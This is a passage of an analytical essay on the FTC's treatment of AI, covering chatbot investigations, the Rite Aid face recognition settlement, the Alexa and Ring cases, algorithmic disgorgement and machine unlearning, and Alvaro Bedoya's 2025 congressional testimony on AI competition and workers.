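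The strength of the First Amendment objection depends on what the FTC alleged. The Constitution does not protect false advertising, so the agency could penalize a company for misleading parents about a chatbot's safety. It is harder to penalize a company for what the chatbot tells a teenager, because a court might treat those words as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words that way in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a boy's suicide, but that ruling was preliminary and does not settle the question.

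The Justice Department never filed the case. Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025) quotes Rebecca Slaughter complaining in September 2025 that the public did not know what had become of it. According to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, the department let its legal deadline pass, which returned the complaint to the FTC, and the FTC did nothing more with it. Snap has an interest in presenting the matter as closed, but misleading its investors about this would be risky, and its account fits what Ferguson had said.

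### Companion chatbots since 2025

On September 11, 2025, however, Ferguson's FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, what they do to protect children, and what they tell parents about the risks. The orders only demanded information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the vote was unanimous. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Holyoak had already called for a study of this kind. Snap, which received one of the orders, told reporters that it shared the agency's concern for thoughtful development, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

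*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) described the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. Meador called chatbots "products like any other", said their makers must obey consumer protection law, and urged the commission to act if later investigations found violations. Much of this resembles Bedoya's position. Meador also saw the difficulty of explaining what AI models do as a reason to study them, whereas Bedoya had mainly warned companies not to use it as an excuse.

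The FTC went further in 2026. CBS and ABC reported that it was investigating AI companies for possible violations of the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Ferguson, who called ignorance about AI "a reason to stay our hand" in his Rytr dissent, now seems to accept that it can be a reason to investigate.

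The two sides still disagree somewhat about free speech. Under the FTC's July 2026 proposal on the "suppression of accuracy", a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers toward an undisclosed goal. As DiResta explains, mistakes alone would not break the law, and a clear disclosure could protect the company. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning covers companies that alter answers to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's. Policing answers at all is odd for an agency whose chair thought that the Rytr and Snap cases threatened free speech, though the FTC can say that it objects to the secrecy and not to the answers.

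The cases the FTC has completed under Ferguson mostly resemble the easy ones in Operation AI Comply. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists. Another company, Workado, advertised an AI-text detector as suitable for general use, although its model was trained mainly on academic writing.

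The FTC has therefore moved much closer to Bedoya's position on chatbots, but so far mainly in what it is willing to investigate. None of the cases DiResta describes involves an honestly advertised chatbot that harmed people, as the invented counselor would be after the company corrected its advertisement. In such a case, the FTC would have to prove an injury and would probably also have to answer the First Amendment objection that Ferguson raised against the Snap complaint.

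## Surveillance, training data and workers

During Bedoya's time at the FTC, the agency's clearest AI case based on unfairness rather than deception was against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used face recognition on its customers. Bedoya had by then worked on face recognition for more than a decade, and he saw surveillance as a civil rights matter as well as a privacy one. Privacy law usually focuses on whether people agreed to give up their information. Bedoya also asked whom a company or police force chooses to watch, whom its system misidentifies, and who is harmed by the mistake.

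### The Georgetown reports

Bedoya had pursued those questions at his Georgetown center. For *The Perpetual Line-Up*, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) spent a year investigating face recognition in American policing and sent more than 100 records requests to police departments. They found that over 117 million American adults, about one in two, had photos in databases that police could search using face recognition. At least 26 states allowed searches of driver's license photos, so many of these people had never been arrested. The 117 million figure counts people whose photos police could search, not people they misidentified.

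Oversight was poor. Of 52 agencies that had used face recognition, four had a public policy on it. Nine said they checked their officers' searches for misuse, but only one could document a working system. The report did not call for a ban, on the grounds that the technology had caught violent criminals. It recommended that police have reasonable suspicion before any search and a court order before most searches of license photos.

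The report's argument about race had two parts. Police arrest Black Americans at higher rates, so mug shot databases probably contain a disproportionate number of them. The software also seemed to make more mistakes on Black faces, but the evidence for this was thin in 2016. The Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology's *Racial Bias*, a page from the report, relies mainly on a 2012 study by Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of whom was an FBI expert.

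The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition systems, has since produced much more evidence. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that ten of the best systems falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans. Klare, now chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. The size of the gap is in dispute, but Bedoya and his colleagues were right that it existed.

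Rudolph, Moy and Bedoya (2017), in *Not Ready for Takeoff*, examined the Department of Homeland Security's face scans of travelers leaving the country by air. The department planned to spend more than $1 billion on the scans. The Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology's summary of the report, also titled *Not Ready for Takeoff*, argues that nobody had shown that many people were leaving under false identities, and that the department didn't seem to know how well the system caught impostors. The scans flagged as many as 1 in 25 travelers for further checks, according to beSpacific's *Face Scans at Airport Departure Gates*.

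### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 and did not tell its customers. The complaint, FTC (2023), describes how the system worked:

1. **The watchlist.** Employees uploaded pictures of people they suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many pictures were blurry stills from security cameras, and Rite Aid generally kept them indefinitely.
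2. **The match.** Cameras compared each customer's face with the list. If the similarity score was high enough, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.
3. **The confrontation.** Most entries told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to check the person's name first, but most entries had no name.
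4. **The missing correction.** Employees were also supposed to record whether each match was right. Over one eight-month period they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts, and pictures that kept causing false matches stayed on the list.

One picture uploaded in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

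Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy, even though its first vendor's contract disclaimed any guarantee of it. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores (Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*), although the program had run for eight years.

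In the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to test it for accuracy and bias, notify people it put on the list, answer their complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The FTC vote was 3-0, but the commission had no Republican members at the time, so the lack of a dissent is little evidence of Republican views on the case.

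Inside Privacy reported that the FTC called the Rite Aid case its first action over alleged discrimination by an automated system. The complaint accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, and used race and sex to show who was most likely to suffer it. It did not depend on the risky theory that discrimination is unfair in itself, so the case would have survived if the errors had fallen equally on everyone. The injuries also went beyond emotional distress, since employees searched people and turned them away from a pharmacy. The FTC would have had a good chance in court.

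Bedoya wanted the settlement to reach well beyond face recognition. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* quotes him calling the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". His other examples included software that screens résumés, places advertisements or sets prices. DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) explains that he held every company that automates important decisions about people's lives to the reasonable-measures standard from his 2023 speech.

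This goes too far as a statement of law, because a consent order binds only the company that signs it. It is still good advice on notice and complaints, which would help a rejected job applicant as much as a shopper. Testing is harder to apply to hiring. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so anyone who knows the right answers can count the errors. There is no such answer to who the best applicant is, so a company has to decide what counts as a fair result before it can test for one. Rite Aid never used the program, because it closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban still applied.

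### Would better accuracy be enough?

Face recognition has improved quickly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the error rate in one NIST test fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But these tests use good photos, and store cameras often produce bad ones.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts when a system scans everyone. Suppose a chain's store has 1,000 visitors a day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, while a shoplifter on its watchlist comes in once a week. The store will get seven false alerts for each correct one. If the software becomes ten times as accurate and the chain responds by installing it in ten times as many stores, the system will produce as many false alerts as before.

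Accuracy also has no bearing on where a company puts its cameras. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in other areas, so a store in those other areas was roughly six times as likely to have the system. Rite Aid prioritized what it called "urban" stores, which may have had more theft, so the figures do not prove that it chose stores by race. But customers in those other areas faced most of the risk. Even a perfectly accurate system would also recognize somebody whom an employee had wrongly put on the list.

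Accurate facial recognition would address much of Bedoya's concern, including the case of the 11-year-old girl, but not all of it. Section 5 does little to address the rest. Being scanned more often than people in another neighborhood is hard to call a substantial injury if nobody stops you, and a store can reply that its customers would suffer more if theft forced it to close. Bedoya seems to have recognized the limits of the settlement. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to be Watched*, he urged legislators who wanted stronger protection against biometric surveillance to write it into law.

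Surveillance can also cost people money directly through surveillance pricing, the use of personal data and algorithms to set different prices for different people. In July 2024 the FTC, with the support of all five commissioners, ordered eight companies to explain their part in it. On January 17, 2025, FTC staff published early findings that pricing tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented, objecting that the agency was rushing out an unfinished study three days before the change of administration. Their objection had merit, because the findings relied heavily on hypothetical examples and did not show how often anyone paid more. The FTC issued a proposal on surveillance pricing in 2026.

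### Alexa and Ring

Companies also want personal data to train their models. Children speak differently from adults, so recordings of them are valuable to companies that make voice assistants. In May 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely. When parents asked Amazon to delete them, it allegedly erased the audio but kept transcripts, which it could use to improve its products. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the FTC.

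The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its rules are much more specific than Section 5. A company may keep a young child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and must delete it if a parent asks. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023) quotes Bedoya's statement, which Khan and Slaughter joined, that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". VentureBeat reported that he also called the settlement a warning to "every AI company sprinting to acquire more and more data".

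Amazon denied breaking the law and said parents could easily delete recordings and transcripts. It confirmed that it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly so parents could see how their children used Alexa and partly to "improve our services". The dispute was therefore mainly about whether Amazon had a good enough reason to keep the recordings for so long and whether its delete button worked.

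Bedoya's slogan is hard to dispute where a clear law applies, but for adults there often isn't one. The FTC could accuse Amazon of deceiving adult users because the company had promised that they could delete their recordings. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that says plainly that it will keep everything and train on it. In September 2024, an FTC staff report on nine social media and video streaming companies found that some kept data indefinitely and that users had little control over how automated systems used it.

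The FTC announced its case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* explains that every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors could view customers' videos. One employee watched thousands of recordings of women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that Ring used videos to train algorithms without consent and relied instead on a line about "product improvement and development" buried in its terms. Bedoya voted for the settlement, under which Ring paid $5.8 million for refunds.

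### How algorithmic disgorgement works

Fines like these may not deter a large company. VentureBeat estimated that $25 million was about two days of Amazon's income. The FTC's other remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete wrongly obtained or wrongly kept data and the models or algorithms built from it. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) gives the main argument for it, which is that if a company can keep the trained model, it loses little by deleting the source files, and breaking the rules may be cheaper than paying for a license.

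The three settlements used this remedy to different degrees:

| Case | Data to delete | What happens to models | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Images from its face recognition system | Rite Aid deletes any built from the images and tells outside firms to do the same | None |
| Ring | Videos and face data from before March 2018 | Ring deletes any built from its review of those videos | $5.8 million |
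| Alexa | Inactive child profiles, and data that users had asked Amazon to delete | Amazon may not use that data for training in future | $25 million |

The Alexa order stopped Amazon from using the recordings but let it keep models already trained on them. This is awkward for Bedoya, because he used the case as a warning to AI companies.

Deleting a model is simple if it is small and the company can build another. It is much harder to remove a few recordings from a large one. A model does not store each example in its own place. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values a little at a time, and each example can affect many of them. There are several ways to deal with this:

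- **Retraining.** The company starts again without the disputed data. This is the most reliable method, but *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes the cost as prohibitive for modern language models.
- **Splitting the data in advance.** The company trains several smaller models on separate portions of the data and averages their results. It can then drop the one that used the disputed data, as *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) explains. This only works if the company planned for it.
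- **Approximate unlearning.** Further training pushes the model away from what it learned. Researchers tried this with the Harry Potter books, and later studies still found traces of them.
- **Filtering.** The company blocks certain answers. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from true deletion, because controlling what a model says does not remove what the data taught it.

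Ordering a company to destroy a large general-purpose model because of a tiny share of its training data looks excessive, but a milder remedy may leave the company with some of the benefit of that data. The threat of disgorgement is therefore most believable against companies like Ring and Rite Aid, whose models were relatively narrow.

### The testimony to Congress

On April 2, 2025, two weeks after Trump fired him, Bedoya testified before a House subcommittee on antitrust. He said that an AI startup needs chips, cloud computing, training data and skilled people, and gave three warnings about the competition for them. Three other witnesses saw early government intervention as the bigger danger, according to the hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

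Bedoya's first warning was about deals between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025 the FTC's staff had reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud company typically invests in the developer in return for equity and a share of revenue, and the developer has to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. Bedoya feared that these deals would give cloud companies a reason to limit other startups' access to computing power. He quoted an internal document in which one provider admitted that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power. The document is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that the partnerships caused it, since chips were scarce throughout the industry.

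The other witnesses described a thriving market. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former FTC chief technologist, said that eleven developers had reached the level of GPT-4 in the past year and that prices for access to leading models had fallen by 80 or 90 percent. He argued that regulation tends to protect big companies, which can afford to comply with it. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute doubted that officials could predict how AI would develop, and recalled an antitrust case against IBM that lasted 13 years before the government dropped it. Joseph Coniglio of ITIF attributed some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's success to partnerships with large companies, though he also warned against assuming that markets always correct themselves.

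These are good reasons not to treat AI models as a monopoly. They are a weaker answer to Bedoya, because we cannot tell from falling model prices whether a startup without a partner can get the computing power to train its own model. His reply was also weak. He pointed out that the chip designer Arm was worth $40 billion when the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying it, and $114 billion on the morning of the hearing. But demand for AI chips soared in between, so Arm might have grown under Nvidia as well.

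In his second warning, Bedoya returned to Alexa and argued again that a company's need for training data does not override privacy law. His third was about workers. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, background actors had described being sent into a tent for a full body scan, often without explanation or extra pay. Those who did get an explanation learned that the studio could use the scan to add them to scenes later. Bedoya said something similar was starting to happen in call centers, where employers appeared to be recording the best performers to build software marketed as a replacement for them. He asked, "Is it fair to force you to train your AI replacement?"

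Bedoya gave examples rather than figures, so it is hard to tell how common this was. But his case for a workplace privacy law does not depend on the antitrust dispute, and no other witness addressed it in an opening statement. Melugin had even said that antitrust was the wrong tool for problems outside economics, which is a reason to write a separate law. Section 5's unfairness test is not well suited either, because it concerns injury to consumers, and a call center worker is not her employer's customer.

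A law that only required consent would not help her much, since she might lose her job if she refused. It would have to forbid some uses of the recordings or make employers pay for them. The actors won some of this in the contract that ended their strike, which required studios to get consent for digital replicas and to pay for their use. Most call center workers have no union to negotiate such terms.
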